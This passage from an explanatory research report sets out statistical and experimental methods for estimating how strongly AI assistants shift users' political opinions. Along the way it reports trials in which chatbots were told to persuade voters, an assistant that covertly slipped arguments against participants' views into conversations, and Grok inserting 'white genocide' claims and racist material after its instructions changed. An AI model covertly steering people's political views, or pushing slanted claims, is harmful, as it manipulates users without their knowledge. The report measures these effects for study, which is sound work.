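In a study of an assistant, the counterpart to related past behaviour is a person's earlier answers to the same or similar questions. Matching users to non-users by age, sex and education is unlikely to be enough. Eckles and Bakshy regard their results as a caution for studies of new or rare behaviours, and opinions on a recently proposed law are new in this sense. An opinion panel also has at most dozens of past answers per person, rather than thousands of recorded actions.

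### What the data imply without a model

Manski recommends starting with what can be inferred from the data alone and then adding assumptions one at a time. Suppose that 15 percent of people use an assistant and have an average opinion of 0.60, while the other 85 percent average 0.50 and have not been influenced by it, even through friends. The national average is 0.515. Without the assistant, the users' average could have been anything from 0 to 1, so the national average would have been between 0.425 and 0.575. The counterfactual shift is therefore between −0.06 and 0.09.

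The width of this range equals the share of people exposed, which depends on what counts as exposure. It is 0.15 if exposure means getting news from chatbots at least sometimes. It is 0.49 if any chatbot use counts, based on the Pew figure for US adults in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). It is 0.77 if seeing AI summaries in search results counts, since *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 percent of adults see them at least sometimes. Many people whom a survey would classify as non-users therefore still see AI summaries, so their opinions are a poor guide to what people would think without AI.

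In the first case, assuming that the assistant moved no user by more than 0.1 narrows the range to between −0.015 and 0.015. But stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility". Panel methods narrow the range much further, so the exact assumptions of each method matter.

### Person and time effects

A person effect is a separate constant for each panel member, which absorbs the effect of everything about them that never changes, such as their upbringing. A time effect is a separate constant for each wave, which absorbs the effect of news that moves everyone equally. With both in the model, the analyst compares how much users changed with how much non-users changed.

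This adds the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the assistant. In the five-wave example they wouldn't have, and the method returns the false effect of 0.12. Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2023), in *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*, think parallel trends are unlikely to hold for many people over any extended period and advise against using this method routinely.

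People's use of the assistant must also be unrelated to their earlier changes of opinion. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) warns that person effects can introduce bias when past outcomes affect current treatment, for example if people who come to agree with an assistant then consult it more. *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects* (2020) proves that the estimates are also biased when effects carry over from one period to the next and treatment is correlated over time. Both conditions hold for a habitual user in an averaging model, because habitual use is correlated over time and each change of opinion carries into every later round.

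Adding the person's previous opinion to the regression accounts for the carry-over but creates another error, called Nickell bias, in short panels. If people's opinions fluctuate around stable personal levels with a true self-weight of 0.95, the regression estimates it at about −0.03 from three waves, so nearly all influence appears to come from outside. The usual corrections use earlier opinions as instruments, but they work poorly when opinions change this slowly.

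The analyst also has to match use and opinion to the right waves. Statistical Horizons, a statistics website, describes a finding by the sociologists Stephen Vaisey and Andrew Miles that a positive effect will often appear negative if it is immediate but the analyst uses the previous wave's value of the cause. An analyst could then conclude that an assistant moves people away from a view when it actually moves them toward it. With three waves, and use that varies independently from one wave to the next, the estimate is minus half the true effect.

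### Common factors

A common-factor model allows the same news to affect people by different amounts:

xᵢ(t) = person i's constant + γᵢF(t) + effect of exposure + noise.

F(t) is a common factor, such as the flow of news on a topic, and γᵢ is person i's loading, meaning how strongly they respond to it. The analyst observes neither and estimates both from how opinions move together. Person and time effects are special cases of this model (*Fixed T Estimation of Linear Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects*, 2021). A person effect is a factor that never changes, and a time effect is a factor with the same loading for everyone.

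In the five-wave example, the adopters moved four times as far as the others between waves 1 and 3, so their loading is four times as large. The others then rose by 0.04 between waves 3 and 5, so the predicted rise for the adopters is 0.16. The adopters rose by exactly that much, so the estimated effect of the assistant is correctly zero.

*High-Dimensional Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2026) allows any correlation between the loadings that govern outcomes and those that govern the explanatory variables, so the people who respond most to the news can also be the ones who use the assistant most.

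The method adds the assumption that a few factors drive opinion and that each person's loadings stay the same. If people begin to follow politics more closely at about the time they adopt an assistant, their loadings rise, and the method wrongly attributes the resulting change in opinion to the assistant. The analyst also needs several waves from before adoption, with enough news in that period to estimate the loadings. This is difficult with short panels, because with 1,000 people and six waves, fitting even one factor means estimating about 1,000 loadings from 6,000 answers.

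The assistant can itself be a common factor. If everyone hears the same stance z(t), and person i gives it a weight of bᵢ, then its contribution is bᵢz(t), which has the same form as a common factor, γᵢF(t). A method that removes common factors will therefore remove the assistant's influence along with the news. *Theory and methods of panel data models with interactive effects* (2014) shows that variables common to everyone, such as prices or the unemployment rate, require additional identification conditions. For an assistant, the most useful variation comes from people who start or stop using it at different times.

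### Gaps in the network

The reflection problem is worst when everyone in a group responds to the same average, but in real networks not everyone listens to everyone else. If A listens to B and B listens to C, but A doesn't listen to C, then a change that begins with C can reach A only through B. Suppose C's trade union changes its advice on a referendum, and B's opinion then moves by 0.10 and A's by 0.02. A's response to B is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. Cohen-Cole (2004) makes the related argument that Manski's reflection problem is a special case that disappears when people care about several reference groups.

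To use a gap, the analyst has to assume that the map of who listens to whom is complete and that the union's advice didn't reach A by another route. The analyst also has to assume that the ties don't reflect a hidden trait that affects opinions, because otherwise the confounding that Shalizi and Thomas describe returns. An assistant makes the assumption about other routes harder to defend, because if A asks it about the referendum and it summarises the union's advice, it closes the gap between C and A.

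Gaps can still help measure how far users pass an assistant's influence on to friends who don't use it. This matters because a comparison of users with non-users understates the effect if the non-users have also shifted. *Testing for Peer Effects in Heteroskedastic Fixed-Effects Panels* (Cai, Li and Guo, 2026) offers a test for influence between panel members that doesn't require a map of the network. A positive result would indicate that non-users are not a clean comparison group, but it wouldn't show how to correct the estimate. *Causal Inference in Longitudinal Data under Unknown Interference* (2021) shows that influence between people can't be distinguished from unobserved factors unless the analyst restricts the form of the effects.

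### Why polls are weaker than panels

These corrections require following the same people over time, but most polls question new respondents each time. Arkhangelsky and Imbens note that an analyst can treat the averages of groups, such as regions or age bands, as if they were members of a panel. The analyst can then use group and time effects, or common factors, but can't remove differences between individuals within a group. These methods don't work with a single national average, because a separate time effect for each date fits the whole series perfectly and leaves no variation from which to estimate the assistant's effect.

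Averages also discard the information needed to resolve the opening example. A person at 0.8 moves up by 0.002 if the source is at 1.0 with a weight of 0.01, and down by 0.010 if the source is at 0.6 with a weight of 0.05. The average moves by 0.005 in both cases. With a large enough panel, an analyst who corrects for survey noise could tell the two cases apart after one round.

Polls that report users and non-users separately have a further weakness because the membership of the two groups changes. Haner reports that the share of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9 percent in 2025 to 15 percent in 2026. Suppose the original 9 percent have an average opinion of 0.60, the newcomers average 0.50, and nobody changes their mind. The average among users still falls to 0.56.

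Grouping people by a fixed characteristic such as birth year avoids this problem but dilutes the effect. If 20 percent of one age group and 10 percent of another use the assistant, and it moves each user by 0.05, the gap between the two groups' averages changes by only 0.005. A pollster asking a yes-or-no question would need about 80,000 respondents in each group for that difference to reach two standard errors.

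## Using trials and changes to the assistant to measure its pull

Comparing users with non-users requires correcting for every way the two groups already differed. A randomised trial assigns people at random to talk to the assistant or not, so on average the groups start with the same interests, news habits and trends in opinion. A later difference between them is then an effect of the assignment. Changes to a deployed assistant can occasionally serve the same purpose without a trial. If a developer rewrites an assistant's instructions overnight, for example, its stance changes for reasons unrelated to its users' opinions that day.

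Trials and changes to the assistant both vary its stance, or users' exposure to it, in a way that users' opinions didn't cause. If the averaging model is right, dividing the resulting shift in opinion by the size of that change in stance or exposure gives an influence weight.

### Trials of persuasive conversations

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran trials around three national elections and randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Waldron (2026) reports the main results in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris's policies moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely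 Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar trials with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

Much of the effect came from factual claims. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbot supporting the Canadian Conservative Pierre Poilievre to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on vote choice fell from 9.8 percentage points to 2.9. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the American effect remained a month later.

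Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that was trying to change their mind, and rated it again. They could stop after two turns, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. They moved 9.4 points on average compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, and those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move participants 15.9 points overall, and those who disagreed at the start 26.5. After a month, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

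In the same study, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A weight from an experiment in which people only read AI text may therefore be too low for an assistant that talks with them.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, added a comparison with campaign advertisements. They tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, participants talked to a chatbot that argued for giving illegal immigrants access to in-state college tuition, watched a short campaign video with the same message, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the campaign video by 13.5. Chatbots that argued against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 points,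 compared with 5.9 for an advertisement tested in an earlier study.

The models' effects differed less from one another than from the advertisement's. On immigration, they ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an earlier experiment with 5,198 people, found no significant difference between chatbots and human campaigners. Chen and colleagues attribute the change in results to newer models. Developers have since replaced those newer models too, so a weight measured with them may already be out of date.

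### From a trial effect to an influence weight

To turn an effect into a weight, divide it by the distance between the chatbot's stance and the participants' starting opinion:

b = effect / (z − x).

If likely Trump voters start at 20 on a scale where 100 is full support for Harris, and the chatbot's stance is 100, the weight is 3.9/80, or about 0.05. The table uses the same start and stance for the other results, expressed on a scale from 0 to 1.

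| Conversation | Shift in opinion | Influence weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Harris chatbot with likely Trump voters | 0.039 | 0.05 |
| Pro-Trump chatbot with likely Harris voters | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Chatbots with Canadian and Polish opposition voters | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Average chatbot with British adults who disagreed | 0.152 | 0.19 |
| Most persuasive chatbot with British adults who disagreed | 0.265 | 0.33 |

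The accuracy of these weights depends on the assumed distances. A chatbot told to promote Harris may still concede points to Trump. If its answers amount to a stance of 80 instead of the assumed 100, the first weight rises from 0.05 to 0.065.

A trial with two opposed chatbots can avoid part of this problem. If one chatbot has a stance of 1 and the other has a stance of 0, and people give both the same weight b, the two groups' average opinions end up b apart wherever they started. Lin and colleagues found that Americans were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot than after talking to the pro-Trump one. Treating the probability of a vote as an opinion gives a weight of 0.03, close to the average of the first two rows. The equivalent weights for Canada and Poland are between 0.06 and 0.10.

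The formula also assumes that people move in proportion to their distance from the stance. The British results roughly fit this assumption, since people who disagreed moved further than average. The field experiment on universal basic income (UBI) in the previous section, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, does not fit it. At the end of that experiment, some participants had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their existing view. People with strong views started furthest from the chatbot's position but moved no more than people near the middle, and possibly less. If everyone moves by 0.1 regardless of distance, the formula gives a weight of 0.1 for someone at a distance of 1 and 0.25 for someone at a distance of 0.4. It is therefore safest to apply a trial's weight only to people who start about as far from the stance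 as its participants did.

Each weight in the table is also per conversation. Someone who has one such conversation a week gives the chatbot a weekly weight of 0.05, and someone who never discusses politics with it gives it zero weight.

Yes-or-no answers need more care, because a small change of opinion can flip someone's answer. In the UBI experiment, the openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 12 percent of the scale's range. The same conversation changed the share of people supporting a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points. The 20.3 points in the immigration trial also measure a change in yes-or-no answers, so putting them into the formula would probably overstate b.

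Economists have a separate measure for such outcomes, the persuasion rate, which *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric, takes from DellaVigna and Gentzkow:

persuasion rate = (difference in support between groups) / (difference in exposure × share not already in favour).

If 40 percent of people would have supported the tuition policy anyway, the chatbots' persuasion rate was 0.203/0.6, or 34 percent. The formula for this rate has the same form as the one for b, with the share left to persuade in place of the distance to the stance. The rate equals b only if each person either switches completely or doesn't move. It is also just as sensitive to exposure. In *Blameocracy*, the rate is 0.94 percent if the rhetoric reached its entire potential audience and 9.45 percent if it reached a tenth of it.

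### What the researchers randomised

These trials randomise the instruction given to the chatbot, not the conversation that follows. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, illustrate the difference with a chatbot told to be rude. A therapist may calm it down, while an internet troll may trade insults with it. Their conversations differ because of differences between the two people, which may also affect their political opinions. Randomisation therefore identifies the effect of the instruction, but identifying the effect of the conversation requires further assumptions.

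The 3.9-point effect is an average over likely Trump voters who were given a pro-Harris chatbot, including those who lost interest or argued back. Comparing long conversations with short ones in the same data would not be a randomised comparison, because participants helped decide how long to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that each additional factual claim went with another 0.30 points of persuasion has the same limitation, because they randomised the instructions, but the claims emerged as the models talked with participants.

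This also affects the weight, because the z in the formula should be the stance the participant heard, which depends partly on what the participant said. Dividing by the stance in the instructions gives a weight for the instructions instead. That weight still helps predict what the same instructions would do to similar people, but it would be different for a population that argued back more.

The measured effect depends on the comparison group as much as on the treatment. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a persuasive conversation with no persuasive conversation, so the effect they measured corresponds to b(z − x). Someone deciding whether to replace a search engine with an assistant needs a trial that compares the two.

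### Answers that nobody designed to persuade

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison. In the study, 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

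Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and GPT-4o's 3.57, a difference of 0.025 when the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1. This is the counterfactual shift from the opening section, b(z − r), with Wikipedia's stance as r. It doesn't determine b, because nobody measured how far apart the two stances were. If they were 0.1 apart, b would be 0.25, and if they were 0.5 apart, it would be 0.05.

Other groups read deliberately slanted summaries from GPT-4o. Those who read a liberal version averaged 3.67 and those who read a conservative version averaged 3.36, a gap of 0.078 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Two stances can't be more than 1 apart on that scale, so if readers gave both versions the same weight b, then b was at least 0.078.

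This trial comes closest of all the trials to ordinary use, since people ask assistants about history and the default summaries were factually accurate. But the researchers chose the events, made sure everyone read about them, and asked for opinions immediately afterwards. The difference between GPT-4o and Wikipedia was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately.

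In the UBI experiment, 3,160 participants used the researchers' assistant for four weeks on subjects they chose themselves. For a randomly selected group, the assistant then began adding brief arguments against their view of UBI. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.05 points on the five-point scale, a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation. That is about 0.012 on the scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the 0.0085 in the previous section, which assumed a smaller spread of opinions. At a distance of 0.8 from the stance, the weight is 0.015 for the whole eight weeks, compared with 0.15 for one open conversation.

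Low exposure explains part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, dividing by 0.51 gives an effect of 0.094 points on the five-point scale, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's 0.49. People who heard any such argument did so in about 2.7 conversations on average, so each of these conversations had roughly a fourteenth of the effect of an open one. They also contained less persuasion, with a median of 54 words in sentences naming UBI, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

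### How far trial results extend to ordinary use

Effects measured in a trial may be much larger than effects outside it. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, one short video advertisement raised support for a policy by 13.5 percentage points among people paid to complete a survey. Vargiu and Nai put a realistic estimate for political advertising's effect on vote choice at less than one point. Opinions on a policy are easier to move than votes, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Outside a survey, people also skip advertisements, hear the other side and forget what they saw.

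The same could happen with chatbots, for several reasons. In most of the trials, the researchers told the models to persuade, which developers don't normally do. Participants had agreed to talk about politics, and in the election trials they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will keep up long, demanding political discussions without pay. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news even if AI use becomes widespread.

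Usage figures support these doubts. The UBI paper cites an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with its assistant Claude in late September 2026. Of these, 5.75 percent touched on politics or social issues, but only about 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. The UBI researchers had expected nearly every treated participant to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added suggested topics and an economics story to the home page, but 40 percent still never encountered it.

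Low exposure and decay can make a trial effect much smaller across a whole population. According to the UK AI Security Institute, 13 percent of eligible British voters had asked a chatbot about their vote. If each had one conversation as persuasive as the pro-Harris one, which had an effect of 3.9 points out of 100, and a third of that effect lasted until polling day, a rough calculation is that average opinion would move by 0.13 × 3.9 × 1/3, or about 0.17 points.

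The usual reply is that people use assistants repeatedly. In PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*, a researcher who found an effect within minutes asks what happens when people interact with these systems for years. In the averaging model, the answer depends on how often people talk to the assistant compared with how fast the effect fades. For example, a person might start 0.8 from the stance, give each conversation a weight of 0.05, and lose two thirds of any shift in a month.

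| Frequency of persuasive conversations | Long-run shift, measured just after a conversation |
|---|---|
| One conversation ever | 0.04 |
| Monthly | 0.06 |
| Weekly | 0.15 |
| Daily | 0.48 |

Monthly conversations add little to the effect of a single conversation, but daily conversations multiply that effect by twelve. This calculation assumes that the twentieth conversation on a question is as persuasive as the first, which seems doubtful if the arguments are the same. It also assumes that the effect keeps fading at a steady rate, but a single follow-up after a month can't show whether the third of the effect that remains will fade too.

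A pilot for the UBI experiment provides the longest record of how the assistant's effect decays. For nine days, the assistant gave some participants a favourable account of social media's effect on mental health and gave others a balanced one, and the researchers paid everyone to discuss the subject. The difference between the groups was 0.17 standard deviations during the pilot, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks. A steady loss of about a sixth each week would leave 0.034 after nine weeks, so the effect seems to have kept fading. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, stubbornness produces this decay by pulling people back towards their initial opinions once a source stops influencing them.

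So far, there is little sign that the effect accumulates. Weekly estimates in the UBI experiment showed no upward trend over the treatment period. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for UBI heard more than twice as many arguments as people with few openings, but their opinions didn't shift more. This is only weak evidence against accumulation, because even the group with more openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks. We can't infer much from it about someone who discusses politics with an assistant every evening.

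The trials could miss two other effects. People who chat with the assistant can pass a change of opinion on to their friends, and a survey of only those who chatted doesn't measure this. A conversation may also make people less sure of an opinion without changing it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a trial with 1,968 people, found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, with no evidence that they could increase it. If lower confidence means lower stubbornness, every other source gains influence as well. A fall in λ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises everyone else's combined share of the next opinion from 0.5 to 0.6, and an estimate of b from the immediate shift would miss this.

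The assistant's weight on people's opinions also doesn't predict what they will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the effects of different models and strategies on behaviour were uncorrelated with their effects on attitudes.

The UBI result is a better starting point than the election trials for a typical user and a question that user rarely raises. The election trials are more relevant to people who seek out political arguments with an assistant, and to what a company could achieve by making its assistant argue openly.

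### Randomly encouraging people to use an assistant

Researchers can't make people use an assistant for months or stop them from using one. They can randomly encourage some of them, for example with a free subscription, and leave the rest alone. Such an encouragement design measures the effect of use by dividing one difference by another:

effect of use = (difference in average opinion) / (difference in the share using the assistant).

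Suppose half of the encouraged group uses the assistant, 30 percent of the other group does, and the encouraged group's average opinion ends up 0.004 higher. Dividing by the 0.2 difference in usage shows that using the assistant moved opinion by 0.004/0.2 = 0.02. If these people started 0.4 from the assistant's stance, the weight is 0.02/0.4 = 0.05 over the study. The UBI experiment's division by 0.51 was the same calculation, with a hidden instruction in place of the encouragement.

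The division is valid only if encouragement affects opinion through use alone. A free subscription might make people think better of the company that gave it, which would spoil a study of opinions on AI regulation. The offer must also not discourage anyone from using the assistant. Even then, the result describes only people who use the assistant because of the encouragement, not enthusiasts, who would have used it anyway.

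These studies need to be large. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 0.2, a difference of 0.004 reaches two standard errors only with about 20,000 people in each group. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month trial with 600 to 900 people in three groups: one with no access to a designated assistant, one with ordinary access, and one with a version told to present several perspectives. With 300 people per group, a difference would have to be about 0.03 to reach two standard errors, more than twice the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion in the UBI experiment.

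The proposal also lists two problems that would shrink the difference in use between the two groups. People given access may not use the assistant, and people in the control group may use a different one. If the difference halves, the study needs four times as many participants for the same precision.

Long trials are feasible. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks as they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with an assistant similar to ChatGPT. They measured psychosocial outcomes, not political opinions. The assigned types of conversation made no overall difference, but people who chose to use the assistant more had worse outcomes. An analyst with only the usage records could have mistaken this association between use and outcomes for an effect of the assistant.

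### Updates and changed instructions

An analyst can estimate the weight without a trial if an update changes the assistant's stance. Before the update, a user with opinion x moves by b(z − x) in one round. If the update raises the stance by 0.2, the user moves by b(z + 0.2 − x), which is 0.2b more. The user's current opinion and any innate opinion cancel out, so the analyst needs to know only how much the stance changed and how much further users moved as a result. If users move 0.004 more than non-users in the next round, the weight is 0.004/0.2 = 0.02.

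The estimated weight depends on how many rounds passed before the survey. If four passed, the same 0.004 implies a weight of only about 0.005 per round. The analyst also needs audits from both before and after the update.

A harder problem arises when an update changes both the assistant's stance and how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o and found effects of 8.6 and 11.8 points, respectively. Suppose an update raises the weight in the same proportion, from 0.02 to 0.027, while the stance moves from 0.8 to 1. For a user at 0.5, the pull per round rises from 0.006 to about 0.0135. Dividing this increase by the 0.2 change in stance gives a weight of about 0.038, higher than the true weight before or after the update.

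Researchers can detect this error using topics on which the assistant's stance stayed the same. If its stance on another topic is 0.8 both before and after the change, and users there also start at 0.5, the pull on them per round rises by about 0.002. If nothing else moved users and they ask about the topic as often as before, only a change in weight can explain that increase.

Changing an assistant's instructions without changing the model should give a cleaner measure of its pull. Grok provides two examples. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Shu and colleagues mention another case, in which Grok produced racist material after its instructions were changed to permit "politically incorrect" claims. Both changes were abrupt, but they also made the news, so people who never used Grok heard about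 them.

Publicity can lower the weight too. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a model persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. Even the discreet instruction in the UBI experiment made participants rate the assistant as more biased and less worth using in future, although they didn't use it less during the trial. Over a longer period, a change of stance could therefore change who uses the assistant, so surveys before and after an update might cover different users.

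### Outages and bans

An outage removes the assistant for reasons unrelated to users' opinions, but it is usually too short to have a detectable effect. Suppose the weight is 0.02 per week, or about 0.003 per day, and users are 0.5 from the stance. A day without the assistant leaves them about 0.0014 further from it than they would have been. With the same spread of individual changes as before, detecting that difference would take about 150,000 users and as many non-users.

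A ban lasts longer and so gives opinions more time to separate, but many people will switch to a rival during it. If the banned assistant has a stance of 0.7, the rival has 0.6, and users give both a weight of 0.02, the ban changes their opinions by only 0.002 in a round. That figure measures what the banned assistant adds to a market with rivals, but it is a poor measure of the influence of assistants in general. People who evade the ban make the comparison even less clear. A government may also impose a ban during a dispute about technology or foreign influence, and the dispute itself can change opinions.

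No published study appears to have used an update, an outage or a ban to estimate how a deployed assistant affects its users' opinions. The nearest is *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), which examined political comments on an online platform before and after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and found that they became more polarised. The paper interprets this as a change in what people posted, not in what they believed.

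### Other events and effects on non-users

In the launch study, other political events around the time of ChatGPT's release could also have shifted opinion. The US Supreme Court had overturned the federal right to abortion in June 2022, the midterm elections took place on November 8, and in December a congressional committee referred Donald Trump for prosecution. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis with false launch dates. A similar jump at a false date would suggest that something other than ChatGPT had caused the change. But this test can't rule out an event that coincided exactly with the real date.

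Events can also change how people use an assistant. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* compared conversations just before and just after the announcement of the 2024 US presidential result. The share about politics rose in the United States and elsewhere, and the tone of Americans' political conversations changed. If an update had been released that week, users would have been discussing politics with the assistant more than usual, and an analyst who assumed normal exposure would have overestimated the weight of each conversation.

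Comparing several topics also helps. Suppose users move 0.004 more than non-users on a topic where the assistant's stance changed by 0.2, and 0.001 more on similar topics where its stance didn't change. The smaller figure probably reflects news or trends that affect users more. Subtracting it leaves 0.003, and dividing that by 0.2 gives a weight of 0.015. This works only if the news or trends would have had the same effect on both sets of topics. That condition fails if an update changes the assistant's stance on a topic already in the news.

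The opposite error occurs when non-users hear the assistant's views from friends who use it. Suppose the update moved users by 0.005, and by the time of the survey their conversations had moved non-users by 0.001. The difference is still 0.004 and the estimate still 0.02, but the correct weight is 0.025. The error is proportionally larger for the effect on the public, because the comparison also leaves out the change in non-users' opinions. If 20 percent of people are users, average opinion moved by 0.0018, while the comparison gives 0.0008.

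Randomising towns as well as people lets a trial measure how far the assistant's influence spreads from one person to another. Researchers could encourage half the residents of some towns to use the assistant and nobody in the others, then compare the residents who weren't encouraged across the two sets of towns. A difference between them would show how far the influence had spread, as long as few friendships cross town boundaries. Online friendships make that hard to guarantee. The number of towns would also limit precision, however many residents answered the survey.

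## Testing an estimate and stating its uncertainty

A regression produces a weight for the assistant even if the assistant has influenced no one. Analysts can check how far to trust that weight by running the same method on cases where they already know the right answer. The first of these checks needs no opinion data, so analysts can run it before the survey.

### Simulated data with a known weight

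The analyst writes a program that simulates a population in which the assistant has a chosen weight, such as 0.05. The program surveys the simulated people as the real study would, with the same sample size, gaps between waves, dropout and noise. The analyst applies the planned method to the simulated survey data, repeats the process about a thousand times, and compares the estimates with the chosen weight. The analyst does this for several weights, one of which should be zero.

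The table shows the average estimates two methods would give in large samples. It uses the earlier survey noise example, with a reliability of 0.8, a stance of 1, and opinions that average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The slope method's estimate is one minus the slope of later answers on earlier ones. The distance method regresses each person's change on their distance from the stance.

| True weight in the simulation | Slope method | Distance method |
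|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.024 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.073 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.122 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.220 |

The slope method fails because its estimates are at least 0.16 too high in every row. An analyst can use the table to correct an estimate, for example from 0.24 to 0.05, only if the simulated noise matches the real noise. If the survey's reliability is 0.9, a slope estimate of 0.24 corresponds to a true weight of 0.16 instead.

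A method can also fail when its estimates are right on average. If the estimates for true weights of 0 and 0.10 overlap heavily, the sample is too small to tell the two apart. If only 700 of 1,000 intervals labelled "95 percent" contain the true weight, the intervals are too narrow. And if the estimate stays the same whatever true weight the analyst chooses, the data don't identify the weight, and the estimate comes from the method's assumptions.

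Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, ran this check on a model of discussions between pairs of language models. Their method recovered the values they had put in. When they left out an effect, the method estimated its strength at about zero and could not determine the opinion it would have pulled towards. This is correct, because the data contain no information about the stance of a source that has no influence. Similarly, in a study of an assistant, if b is near zero, the interval for an unknown stance should cover most of the scale.

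A simulated population follows whatever rule the analyst programs, so passing this test shows only that the method works if that rule is true. The analyst should also simulate populations that break the rule, for instance with an assistant that echoes its users' opinions, and see how wrong the estimate becomes.

### Placebo sources and questions

A placebo source is one that can't have influenced the panel, such as an assistant that isn't available in the country. The analyst audits its answers to the survey questions and adds its stance to the regression alongside the real assistant's. The placebo's weight should be close to zero. If the real assistant has a weight of 0.04 and the placebo has 0.03, the regression is probably measuring something other than use of the assistant.

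The regression has to include both the real assistant and the placebo, because assistants often give similar answers and a placebo fitted alone could pick up the real assistant's influence. The placebo's stances must also differ from the real assistant's on enough questions for the regression to separate them.

A fitted model can show an outside source that doesn't exist. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) had groups of 30 copies of a language model discuss climate change, vaccines or gun control, and fitted opinion models to their posts. Prediction improved most when the researchers added a term that pulled every member towards the same opinion, which cut the error in the predicted average by up to 88 percent. This term is mathematically the same as a source with a fixed opinion. Its weight in the fullest model was between 0.17 and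 0.37, although no outside source took part in the discussions. The researchers think it may reflect the models' training, the prompts or the way they scored the posts. An analyst with only the opinion scores could have mistaken this pull for an assistant's influence.

Placebo questions are those that nobody asks the assistant or on which it takes no side. If nobody asks, or the assistant refuses to answer, it can't directly change users' opinions. If it gives balanced answers, it may still draw users towards the middle. The average of a group centred on 0.5 should then stay the same while its spread shrinks.

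Using many placebo questions also gives a more realistic margin of error. Suppose that, across 20 of them, the difference between users' and non-users' changes averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.004, when sampling error alone would produce 0.002. On the question of interest, the difference is 0.006. That is three standard errors from zero if we count only sampling error, but 1.5 standard deviations if we use the variation across questions where the assistant had no effect.

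### Effects before adoption

The analyst can run the same regression on waves from before anyone in the panel used the assistant, treating future adopters as users. In the five-wave example, future adopters were already moving 0.03 more per wave than everyone else. They started 0.6 from the assistant's stance, so the method would give the assistant a weight of 0.05 before any of them had used it.

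Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the standard error of the weight is 0.01, a false weight of 0.02 would be statistically significant only about half the time. The analyst should therefore publish the pre-adoption estimate and its interval, not just report that it wasn't significant. The test also can't detect news that arrives after adoption.

### Rival update rules

The next check is to refit the data under other rules for how people change their minds. In the table below, the assistant's stance is 1 and three equal groups start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Under the bounded-confidence rule, people average only with sources whose opinions are close to their own, here within 0.6.

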